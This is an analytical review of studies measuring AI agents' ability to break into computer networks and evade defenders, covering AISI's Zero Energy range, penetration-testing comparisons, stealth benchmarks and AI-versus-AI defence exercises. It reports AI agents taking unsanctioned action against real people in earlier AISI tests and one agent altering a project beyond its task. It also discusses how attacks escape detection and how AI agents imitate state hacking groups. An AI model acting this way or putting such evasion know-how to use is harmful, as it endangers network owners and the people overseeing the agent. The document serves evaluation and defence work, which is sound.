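AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. In its reply, reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and that wider access requires an additional security check. The Zero Energy runs are therefore weak evidence about the public product, but good evidence of what the model can do if someone gets around the safeguards or has legitimate access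 without them.

The agents also had no internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI used to provide it in some cyber tests, to give agents the tools an attacker would have, but tightened its controls after agents took unsanctioned action against real people. A real attacker could look up manuals, download tools and search for newly published flaws. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might also get a stalled run going again.

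For these reasons AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right about the network as it stood, where more help could only have made the attack faster or cheaper. It is less clear for the network as designed, because the same models might succeed less often with the router repaired and the Windows protections on, and the published runs don't establish a minimum success rate under those conditions.

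### Twelve runs on one network

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this version of Zero Energy. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is p¹², which falls to 2.5% when p is about 0.74. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate therefore runs from about 74% to 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes, the lower limit is about 72% if the interrupted run is excluded and about 62% if it counts as a failure. Both models probably solve this network most of the time.

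The interval applies to further runs on the same network. It does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into at least 74% of hardened networks. AISI sampled runs on only one network, so the results are very weak evidence about others.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that some hardened networks have an opening that the model always finds and that the rest have none. Every network would produce either twelve successes or twelve failures, so the eleven runs after the first would add no information. Even if AISI had picked Zero Energy at random from all hardened networks, one solved network would give a lower limit of only 2.5% for the share that the model can solve. If one network in forty were solvable, a random draw would pick a solvable one 2.5% of the time. To get the 74% limit for networks, AISI would have to draw twelve at random, and the model would have to solve them all.

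In reality a model probably succeeds on some networks every time, on some never and on others occasionally. Statisticians express how much repeated runs are worth in such cases as an effective sample size:

effective number of networks = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of runs on one network and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same network. If the choice of network makes no difference, ρ is 0 and twelve runs are worth twelve networks. If the network settles the outcome completely, ρ is 1 and twelve runs are worth one. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 1.8, and even a thousand runs would be worth slightly less than 2.

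Estimating ρ requires runs on more than one network, because ρ depends on how much results differ between networks. AISI has a suitable statistical framework, HiBayES, which it describes as accounting for the "hierarchical structure" of evaluations (for instance, runs belong to tasks and tasks to larger groups). If AISI ran the same models on several ranges without planted routes, it could use such a framework to estimate how much the choice of network matters.

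AISI and SpecterOps also designed Zero Energy rather than picking a network at random, and a second range from the same people might reflect the same habits and oversights. A dozen networks from a dozen unconnected teams would be a much better sample than a dozen from one team, even if each model attacked each network only once.

None of this affects AISI's conclusion that the models can compromise "a simulated, hardened enterprise network with no known attack path", because that conclusion covers only the network tested. Predictions about other networks have to be based on how closely those networks resemble Zero Energy, and the NCSC has information about this that the test could not provide.

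### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

On the same day, Peter Haigh argued in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for all organisations. Help Net Security reported that he considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models would compromise some UK companies' networks without any human direction, given the security practices the NCSC often sees. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also said the results are not evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team".

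Haigh argues that because the models broke into a fairly secure network, they should also be able to break into some of the many working networks that are less secure. This argument does not depend on the success rate.

The argument is weak where it treats one network as "less secure" than another overall. A company can have worse passwords and older servers than Zero Energy and still be harder for an agent to attack, because its router is set up correctly or because a security firm watches its alerts overnight. The argument is reliable only for networks that are no stronger than Zero Energy at any point where the attack could have failed.

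There are almost certainly some of these in the UK. In ITPro's article on the annual report, Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell complains that default passwords, weak credentials, exposed systems and poorly secured remote access are still being discussed. Some organisations with problems like these will also have no effective monitoring. Haigh's claim that some networks would fall is therefore well supported, but their share of the total is unknown and can't be worked out from incident counts. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, but that number depends on whom attackers targeted and who reported the attacks, as well as on how many networks were vulnerable.

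An attacker also needs more than a vulnerable network. Mathur quotes the institute's list of remaining barriers, which includes the safeguards and monitoring on frontier models and the need to gain initial access and to avoid or outpace any security team.

Haigh expects the first of these barriers to weaken. Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's monitoring, and he expects open models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He reads AISI's work as showing that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. That lag would mean January to March 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, or roughly mid-March to mid-May if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November.

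These dates are less certain than the arithmetic makes them look. AISI's published comparison, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, found a lag of four to seven months. AISI cautioned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models came later still. The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after AISI reported the first completions by Mythos Preview, but in only one of ten runs.

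Haigh advised organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet, patch within hours, monitor continuously, protect administrator accounts and retire old systems they can't maintain. He also told them to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This last piece of advice has strong support, since no model had completed even The Last Ones before April 2026. The case for monitoring comes from general security experience, because nobody monitored Zero Energy and its results therefore can't show how much difference monitoring makes.

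### FrontierCyber and two meanings of "hardened"

Irregular's FrontierCyber has no planted weaknesses either, and it covers many targets instead of one. The challenges use real software and hardware, and each sets a concrete security objective. Some require the model to discover a new flaw, and others to exploit a known flaw in a realistic system. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular breaks the success rates down by difficulty:

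| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels don't reliably predict how well a model will do. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The Elite challenges do seem to be much harder, since neither model solved any.

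The same two models differed much more on Zero Energy than on FrontierCyber. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. On FrontierCyber, it rose from 15% to 38%, and GPT-6 Astra still failed against most of the targets. Both results can be right, because a moderate improvement in a model can take it from always failing to always succeeding on a single network. Across many targets, the same improvement lets the model succeed against only some more of them, so the average rises more gradually.

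With 226 challenges, FrontierCyber also comes closer to giving a rate across targets. If the challenges were independent random draws from a population of products, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's rate would be about 32% to 45%. But Irregular chose the challenges, and results on related products may be correlated, so the real uncertainty about other products is greater. The rate also applies to single products, not to company networks, which combine many products and depend on how administrators have connected them.

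Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas AISI reports that GPT-6 Astra compromised a hardened network in all 11 of its completed runs. These findings are compatible because the two organisations use "hardened" differently. AISI applies it to a network set up with separate forests, protected administrator accounts, encrypted traffic and endpoint protection, while Irregular applies it to an individual product with its protections switched on. In Irregular's tests, for instance, GPT-6 Astra successfully attacked a browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's sandbox was disabled.

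Zero Energy would probably not qualify as fully hardened by Irregular's standard, because AISI had turned off Credential Guard and related protections and had left out recent updates. An attacker can also compromise a network on which every product is secure if the connections between them are badly configured.

OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability covers both meanings. A model can reach it either by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or by devising and carrying out novel attacks from start to finish "against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal. FrontierCyber is more relevant to the first condition and Zero Energy to the second.

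## Live networks and networks built for human exercises

Zero Energy had no planted route, but AISI still built it to be attacked. A working organisation's network grows out of years of purchases, repairs and staff changes, and often nobody has a complete list of what is on it. Penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission, routinely work on such networks. Their reports help in judging what AI agents do because they show how an attack proceeds when the attacker has no map of the network.

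### A human team without a map

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red teams, which imitate real attackers to test an organisation's defences. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an assessment of about three months at an American critical-infrastructure organisation that had asked for one. The team started with no knowledge of the organisation's systems.

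The team's first attempt failed. It sent tailored phishing emails to 13 people, and one recipient ran two malicious files, but a security product the team didn't know about stopped both. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found an old, unpatched service. Through it, the team discovered a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a web server. An earlier security tester had probably left it, and the organisation's defenders didn't know it existed.

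The team then found 61 private login keys and a working password in a shared file store. Within a week it had lasting access to four servers, and about two weeks after getting in, it controlled a Windows domain controller.

Several of its attempts also failed. It could not crack the password hash of any of the 115 service accounts it targeted. For weeks it held a set of administrators' workstations, hoping that someone would connect one to a more sensitive network, but it lost access to them without gaining anything. It never found a route to the network containing the devices that run the organisation's physical equipment.

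The defenders started hunting for the intruders only after CISA had notified them of the flaw that let the team in. For several weeks they did fairly well, cutting off access until the team held only four machines. The team and its contacts in the organisation later agreed that the defenders would stop blocking and only watch, so the final extent of the break-in does not show what the team could have achieved against continued resistance.

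Detection varied widely within this one organisation. The defenders caught much of the activity on Linux machines but missed most of it on Windows. They never noticed the team in an older part of the network that had no endpoint protection. The software that stopped the phishing files had raised an alert, but nobody read it. When the team later staged 13 events to provoke a response, two of the nine users who saw simulated ransomware reported it.

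### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents and human professionals the same task on a large research university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. The ten professionals each had an account with a student's permissions and up to ten hours of active work over four days. The researchers ran six existing AI agents and two versions of ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, in which a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents and a separate component checks each finding before submission.

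Participants had to find and report vulnerabilities, and the researchers scored the valid ones for severity and technical difficulty.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
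| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and cost $59 an hour. The paper's abstract gives a cost of $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which came seventh. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the time of the people who supervised the agents and checked their reports.

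ARTEMIS's second place is also fragile. It led the next professional by 5.2 points, less than the 8 points a single critical vulnerability earns for severity alone. It would have come third if ranked by number of valid findings. The researchers ran each version once, and they designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system. A safer conclusion is that the better version performed about as well as a strong professional on this network.

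The agents made false reports much more often than the professionals. Two of the better version's 11 submissions were invalid, as were five of the cheaper version's 11. The ten professionals made 71 submissions, of which two were invalid. In one case, ARTEMIS took a server's "OK" response to mean that a default password had worked, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen the login page at once.

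ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness in a remote-control tool with a graphical web interface, while ARTEMIS examined the same tool, reported only minor misconfigurations and moved on. But working through text commands also helped it. None of the professionals broke into an old server whose outdated encryption kept modern browsers from loading its page, but both versions of ARTEMIS did.

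Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. With these hints, which nobody would give it on an unmapped network, it found each vulnerability at least once. The researchers conclude that the agent mainly struggled to recognise where a weakness might be, since it could usually exploit one when pointed towards it.

Puzzle scores would not have predicted these results. On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the puzzles in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference the researchers attribute to chance. On the live network, the same model scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent. CyAgent stopped after less than two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could summarise its progress, clear its memory and continue for the full ten hours, an ability that matters little in a short puzzle.

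The university had given permission, and its rules prohibited disruptive or destructive actions. A researcher watched every agent and could stop it. The IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study can't show whether the agents could have avoided detection or kept going if defenders had tried to stop them. The study also rewarded participants for finding weaknesses. An agent could score well without linking them into an attack on a particular target, which is what CISA's team spent most of its three months trying to do.

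The study does show that models from 2025 could at least find and exploit individual real weaknesses on a network that nobody had prepared for them.

### How early errors compound

Networks built for human exercises are a compromise between a test range and a live network, because they imitate a real organisation in some detail but mistakes on them do no harm. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used one from a large Singaporean defence exercise, with 46 machines, most of them Windows computers, in four compartments. Experts had needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for the three-day exercise, and the researchers wanted to know whether existing AI tools could do this work.

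Cochise, a specialised attack tool, and OpenHands, a general coding agent, each ran three times with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both found machines, services and possible weaknesses, but only OpenHands broke in. It did so in all three runs, though its connection to the compromised machine failed eight times in total and it never reached a second machine.

Tung and colleagues compared the tools' choices with what they would expect of a skilled tester. Cochise ruled out attacks it hadn't tried because a version number looked wrong, and it kept returning to minor weaknesses on one server. Each time OpenHands recovered its connection, it resumed exploring without first making the connection stable. It also searched only one internal subnet for further targets. The researchers think such errors compound because each stage of an attack depends on what the agent found or secured in the one before.

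On an unmapped network, an early mistake changes what the agent attempts later, unlike in the arithmetic for a 32-step range, where each step had a fixed chance of success. Suppose only one machine on a network is vulnerable and the agent's attack on it works 80% of the time. If the agent crosses that machine off its list after a failed attack, its overall chance of success stays at 80%, however much of its budget it uses on the others. If it makes one more independent attempt on the machine, the chance rises to 96%. Extra tokens therefore help most when an agent retests its own conclusions.

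Six runs on one network illustrate the problem but can't show how common it is. The comparison with experts is based on the researchers' judgement, because they gave no human testers the same trial. Infrastructure faults ended the runs after 2 to 5.5 hours, so either tool might have got further with more time.

An earlier study, *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), measured the errors more closely. It introduced MHBench, a benchmark of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. In a detailed analysis of some of these networks, 47% to 90% of the best existing system's actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and the network. The system carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant actions incorrectly. When such an error caused an attack on one machine to fail, the system also lost the chance to discover anything beyond that machine.

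Their remedy was Incalmo, a scaffold in which the model decides what to do next, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary programs carry it out. With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo reached at least one important target in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the best earlier system using the same model. Much of what looked like weak planning was evidently trouble with execution and record-keeping, which conventional software can fix.

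Incalmo succeeded on over 90% of MHBench's networks, but when Lin and colleagues ran it on the university network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing. They blamed its rigid sequence of tasks. This was one run with GPT-5, a model that Singer and colleagues had been unable to test because its safeguards blocked the attacks. MHBench uses only known vulnerabilities and has no defenders. Anthropic, whose models featured in the work, acknowledged that some of Incalmo's tools were made for those scenarios and that threatening real networks would require new tools.

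Newer models need less of this help. In *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a later account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 attacking with standard open-source tools. The model recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote working code to exploit it at the first attempt. Anthropic says the model can now do without Incalmo "on some networks". Yet the same model never got past the first machine on the Singaporean exercise network. Neither result would have predicted the other well, though differences between the scaffolds may explain part of the gap.

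### Eight networks instead of one

*AgentCyberRange*, from Fudan University, tests agents on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines in total. Of these, 43 belong to an intended attack route, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. In the basic setting, the agent receives the addresses of the entry points and has to take over as many machines as it can, leaving a file on each as proof.

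GPT-5.5 averaged a success rate of 31.7% over three attempts, about twice the 15.0% of the next best model, Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus figure leaves out 12 runs in which the model refused to continue. GPT-5.5 reached 43.9% when counting everything it achieved in at least one of its three attempts.

These averages hide large differences between networks. On some ranges the best agents took over nearly every machine, and on others they never got past the entry point. An average of about 32% could come from an agent taking control of about a third of the machines on each of eight networks, or from one taking control of 85% on three networks and none on the other five. In the second case, the agent is a serious danger to a company whose network resembles the first three, but for now it poses little threat to one whose network resembles the other five.

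The formula for effective sample size shows how much testers gain by spreading their runs across networks. With m networks and n runs on each, the effective number of networks is mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is again the correlation between runs on the same network. At ρ = 0.5, 24 runs on one network give an effective number of about 1.9, while three runs on each of eight networks give 12. The true figure for the eight networks may be lower because one team designed them all.

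Results also varied between runs on the same network. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 used a standard attack toolkit against a vulnerable service and failed. In another, it wrote its own code to attack the same service and succeeded. Testers who saw only one of these attempts could have concluded either that the model could get through that machine or that it couldn't.

On one of the ranges that no agent completed, the agents took over the company's internal wiki but did not search it thoroughly for passwords that would have led them to the source code and then to the next target. PentestGPT-V2, a scaffold designed for penetration testing, failed in the same way. CISA's team made its fastest progress through this kind of search for passwords.

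*AgentCyberRange* leaves out phishing, cloud accounts and attacks on Windows domains, which were central to CISA's assessment. It stops each run after two hours or 500 steps. Every network has a planted route, so the results show how well agents find a route when one exists.

### What makes an unfamiliar network harder or easier

*AgentCyberRange* provides the best measurement of what an attacker loses by not knowing a network, because it tested agents with and without hints. Giving GPT-5.5 a map of the subnets raised its average only from 31.7% to 32.5%, and none of the other five models gained more than a percentage point. Naming the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's average to 46.3% and improved every other model's result. On these ranges, at least, not knowing which services were vulnerable hurt the agents much more than not knowing the layout. This suggests that undocumented or unusual services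 would slow an agent down, because it would have to work out what they are and whether they have a flaw. No one has tested this by adding such services to a network and repeating the runs.

False leads probably lower success as well. The Fudan researchers saw agents waste many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and in the runs that Singer and colleagues analysed, most commands did not advance the attack. But none of these studies tested agents on the same network with and without false leads.

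The evidence about fragile systems is weaker still. OpenHands lost its connection eight times, which shows that instability can hold an agent back, but the agent's own method or the test equipment may have caused the disconnections. A crashed server on a live network could plausibly also alert the staff, but the university study could not test this because its rules prohibited anything that might crash a server.

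Neglected systems can make an attack easier. CISA's team got in through the forgotten web shell, and ARTEMIS broke into a server too old for a modern browser. These cases don't show how often an agent would find such an opening. In CISA's case, the organisation's security team had warned about the outdated software, but management had accepted the risk.

Large networks probably offer more entry points. Suppose one machine in a thousand has a flaw that an agent can exploit, independently of the others. A network of 46 machines then has about a 4.5% chance of containing at least one such machine, and a network of 8,000 is almost certain to contain one. This rate is invented, and real flaws come in clusters because organisations copy the same set-up to many machines. An agent also has to reach the vulnerable machine and recognise it. Still, the university results are consistent with many openings.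 Every professional found a critical vulnerability within ten hours, and most of the other vulnerabilities were each found by only one or two people.

These features often occur together. An old, sprawling network has more neglected servers to exploit and more useless machines to waste time on, and none of these studies measured which effect is stronger. An attacker who can choose among many organisations doesn't need to know, because an agent that fails on most networks can keep trying others. For that attacker, the share of networks on which the agent does very well matters more than its average performance.

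## Ranges with active defenders and tests of evasion

An agent can try one network after another at little risk only while nobody is watching. To find out how it would do against a competent security team, testers need a person or program that tries to catch it.

### The parts of stealth

Testers can measure at least five parts of stealth separately: how many alerts an attack sets off, how long the defenders take to recognise the intrusion, how long they then take to stop it, what traces the attacker leaves, and whether those traces reveal who the attacker was.

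An attacker can do well on one measure and badly on another. In CISA's red-team exercise, for example, one alert did not lead to detection because nobody read it. The measure that matters also depends on the attacker's aim. A criminal who encrypts a company's files for ransom needs to avoid detection only until the encryption is finished. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to stay undetected that whole time, and may also care a great deal about not being identified afterwards.

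Common benchmarks record almost none of this. Cybench counts flags, and AgentCyberRange counts captured machines. AISI's headline results for The Last Ones and Zero Energy report steps, completed runs, times and costs.

### Agents that nobody told to be stealthy

Dawson and Wood (2026), in *StealthBench*, built 14 small tasks around mistakes they had seen agents make in real security testing. Each task has a careful solution and a reckless one. For example, an agent can prove it has gained an administrator's powers carefully, by reading a page, or recklessly, by changing live data. Three language models read the full record of the run and vote on whether the agent was careful. They consider, among other things, how it handled stolen passwords, how many unnecessary requests it made and whether it left traces that could identify it.

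Eight models solved the task in 68.4% of 771 runs, but they both solved it and passed the vote in only 43.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest combined rate, at 53.8%. The prompt did not mention stealth, so these figures are closer to a measure of propensity than of capability. A model that was careless here might do better if its user told it to hide.

Dawson and Wood conclude that capability and stealth are largely independent, but their figures suggest a negative relationship. Across the eight models, the correlation between the share of runs solved and the average stealth score on solved runs is about −0.74, and the two models that solved the least had the best stealth scores.

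The results don't show that weaker models are more careful, because the tasks differ so much. On one task, every run succeeded and passed the vote, while on another, agents succeeded in 70% of runs but never passed. A weak model that mostly solves tasks with an obvious careful solution will get a high average without being any more careful than the others. Comparing models only on tasks they all solved would remove most of this problem.

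The judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, were also among the models tested. Any two of them agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, but they could share the same errors, and Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with human experts to future work. The tasks contain no defender or detection software, so the results show what the models did and what traces they left, but not how soon anyone would have noticed.

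In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved its task with a harmless test, but it kept testing and altered an existing project. The extra actions gained it nothing, and each one would have given a real defender another chance to detect it.

### Irregular's flat evasion score

Irregular tests evasion as a capability, in one of the three groups of short tasks that make up its Atomic Challenges. Irregular reports these average success rates:

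| Group of tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. It never failed in the other two groups, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. Irregular's assessment does not give the number of evasion tasks or the rule for passing one. If every task counts equally, there must be at least five, because with only four, two of them unsolved, the average could not exceed 50%.

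An average over so few tasks can hide large differences between them. If there were five tasks, the two unsolved ones would cap the score at 60%, and GPT-6 Astra would be succeeding about 87% of the time on the other three. Each task would be worth 20 points, so a large gain on one could cancel a large loss on another. If Irregular made ten attempts at each of the five tasks, two equally good models could easily score up to 10 points apart by chance, and chance could also hide a real improvement of several points.

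The newer model may really be no better at evasion. Evasion may be harder to learn than exploitation because an agent can see at once whether an exploit works, but often can't see whether an alarm has gone off elsewhere. Alternatively, both models may be close to their ceiling on the easier evasion tasks and far from solving the two hardest. Results for each task would show which explanation is better.

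The flat score is weak evidence that evasion is lagging behind exploitation. It does not show how often either model would escape notice in a real attack, because a whole attack contains many more actions that a defender might see than a short task does.

### AI attackers against AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker against an AI defender working on the same network at the same time. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics makes for customers to run on their own machines.

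Some of the tests used networks from MHBench in 60-minute sessions. On a 6-machine network, the attacker captured all 6 flags without a defender and 4 when a defender protected a single web server. On a 30-machine network, it captured 20 flags without a defender and between 18 and 21 with a defender on one machine. When defenders controlled every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

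These zeros are less impressive than they look. On the larger network, the defenders set the firewalls to refuse connections before the attacker had a secure foothold, which made every server unreachable. A company that did this would lock out its own staff and customers, but the study did not score defenders on keeping services running. The zeros also don't measure the attacker's stealth, because the defenders didn't need to detect anything.

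The larger tests used two ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for military and corporate clients. One range imitates a technology company, and the other a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defender had a map of the network, the administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start.

| Range | Defender | Attack lasted | Machines taken over | First detection | Attack contained |
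|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 | – | – |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 | About 2 h | Never |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 | About 20 min | Never |
| Military | None | About 48 h over several sessions | All 15, plus 1 outside the original network | – | – |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 | 32 min | 16 min later |
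| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 | Never | Never |

On the enterprise range, the Opus 4.6 defender roughly tripled the time the attacker needed but did not stop it from taking control of the domain. The defender had changed the staff's passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new staff passwords. The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker much sooner but did little to stop it, and later locked itself out of its own machine.

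On the military range, the comparison with the undefended baseline is uneven because the attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over everything, while the defended runs lasted less than seven hours. In one undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took over only three machines. The gap between three and none is much smaller than the gap between 16 and none. The run against alias2-mini suggests that the network's own setup explains much of the result, because the attacker made no progress even though this defender never detected it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit strong passwords and limits on repeated logins that were already in place.

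The paper's abstract gives the attacker's success rate against defenders as 0% to 55%, but its tables include higher results. The attacker got 21 of 30 flags (70%) in one defended run and 11 of 13 machines (85%) in another.

The prompt told Opus 4.6 to work slowly, blend in with normal traffic and cover its tracks. It was still noisy, setting off 4,157 alerts in the first 32 minutes on the military range. Because the model failed to hide when told to, this is some evidence about its capability, unlike the careless runs in StealthBench. The result applies to one model in one scaffold, and newer models may do better. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

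### Twenty runs with imitated state groups

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, returned to the same two ranges in June. They instructed Opus 4.6 to imitate five hacking groups that analysts link to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean states. Each imitated group attacked each range once against each of the two defenders, for 20 runs in total. Each attack lasted about five and a half hours, and the defender again had a 30-minute head start.

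The paper reports that all ten enterprise runs ended in compromise and all ten military runs ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, but two of these results do not fit its definitions. It defines compromise as control of the domain or of at least three machines, and a successful defence as the loss of at most one machine. In one enterprise run counted as a compromise, the attacker took two machines and got no further. In one military run counted as a successful defence, the attacker also took two machines, after the defender's session had ended.

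Even so, the difference between the ranges is large, and Balassone and colleagues attribute it to network layout. The military range has well-separated segments, whereas an intruder on the enterprise range can move around easily after getting in. This explanation is plausible, but the ranges also differ in their passwords and other protections, and the April baselines had already shown that the military range was much harder without any defender. Ten runs on each range are enough to establish that these two networks differ, but identifying the feature responsible would require runs on one network with that feature switched on and off.

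The defender still affected how much the attacker compromised. On the enterprise range, the attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Balassone and colleagues found that the most effective defence was replacing preset passwords on security tools before the attack began.

Early detection mattered less. In the runs where the attacker was detected, the defender took between 8 minutes and about 2 hours to notice it. The 8-minute detection came in the run that went worst for the defender, in which the attacker took over 12 machines, including the defender's own. The paper's text mentions three runs without detection, but its table lists four. In one of the four, on the military range, the attacker took over no machines, even though the defender never noticed its more than 80,000 login attempts.

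On the study's enterprise range, 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used appear in the public profile of the group they were imitating. Balassone and colleagues argue that almost anyone could now pass for a state group, which would make techniques a less reliable way to identify attackers.

The percentages alone do not establish this, because the profiles are long and contain many common techniques. An agent with no group to imitate might also match a large part of one. The study did not include such an agent or report any test in which analysts tried to name the group behind a run. All five imitations opened their attacks in the same way, so a defender who saw only the opening could not have told them apart and would have had little basis for blaming a particular state.

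Both papers come largely from employees of Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, who have a commercial interest in the defender model and the ranges. The June paper declares no competing interests. In its promotional article *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, Alias Robotics recommends alias2-mini to defence ministries based on the April results but omits the model's failure on the enterprise range. The papers report that failure in detail, which is a reason to trust their numbers more than the article.

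In *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a university study without this link, a stronger defender did lower the attacker's success rate. The AI defender first had noisy logs, then clean logs with detection rules, then also information about the attacker's usual methods, and the success rate fell at each step. The attacker and defender take turns in this test, so the attacker gains nothing by being fast.

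### A Windows domain with endpoint protection

Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested five models on a running Windows domain at the National Research Council of Canada. The laboratory network was isolated, but it had endpoint protection and many of the usual difficulties of remote administration. The agents started with a foothold on one machine and had to reach a protected file on another.

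With a plan written by experts, three of the models completed all nine steps of the simpler scenario, and the best models completed six of the ten steps in a harder one. Without a plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in the simpler scenario, completing 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself. One of the four it missed was getting access to the target, so the attack failed even though the model completed 80% of its tasks. All these figures come from the best of several runs, and a typical attempt would have gone worse.

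The results are not evidence that agents can get past endpoint protection unnoticed. In the simpler scenario, the first step of the experts' plan was to switch the protection off. This took one agent four attempts, and nobody recorded whether the attempts would have alerted a security team. A company that monitors its machines would probably want to know at once if the protection on one of them stopped.

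The plan also ended with steps for removing the attacker's tools, which the judging model checked. These steps cover a small part of the traces an attack leaves, since deleting a program does not delete the record that it ran. Mamun and colleagues leave detectability to future work, but note that much of what their agents did matches behaviour that standard security products already look for. The agents also repeated themselves. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried and failed 15 times to obtain an administrator's credentials.

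### The chance of staying unseen

A simple model shows why repetition is costly. Suppose an attack consists of n actions and the defender detects each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole attack stays unseen is

P(unseen) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an attack takes 100 actions and each has a 2% chance of detection, the attack goes undetected about 13% of the time. If the chance is 0.5% per action, it goes undetected about 61% of the time. An agent that needs twice as many actions, because it retries and explores dead ends, lowers those figures to about 2% and 37%. Halving the number of actions helps about as much as halving the risk of each, so a model that gets better at hacking may become harder to detect just because it makes fewer mistakes.

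It is a poor assumption that each action's chance of detection is independent when one blind spot hides many actions. If each of the 80,000 unnoticed login attempts had independently carried even a one in 10,000 chance of detection, the chance of all of them going unnoticed would have been only about 0.03%. The defender much more likely wasn't looking at the relevant records. In the April experiment, the same defender model had watched the internal network while the attacker worked on the outer one.

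Blind spots can greatly raise the chance that an attack goes undetected. If half of all companies detected each action 4% of the time and the other half never detected anything, the average detection rate would still be 2%. But an attack of 100 actions on a randomly chosen company would go undetected about 51% of the time, compared with 13% if every company had the average rate.

Dependence can also work against the attacker. Many systems ignore one failed login but raise an alarm after a burst of them, so later attempts are riskier than earlier ones. A defender that has noticed something odd will also usually look harder at everything else. Detection becomes less likely if the attacker gains control of the defender's tools, as happened in eight of the ten enterprise runs in the June study, and the original value of q no longer applies after that point.

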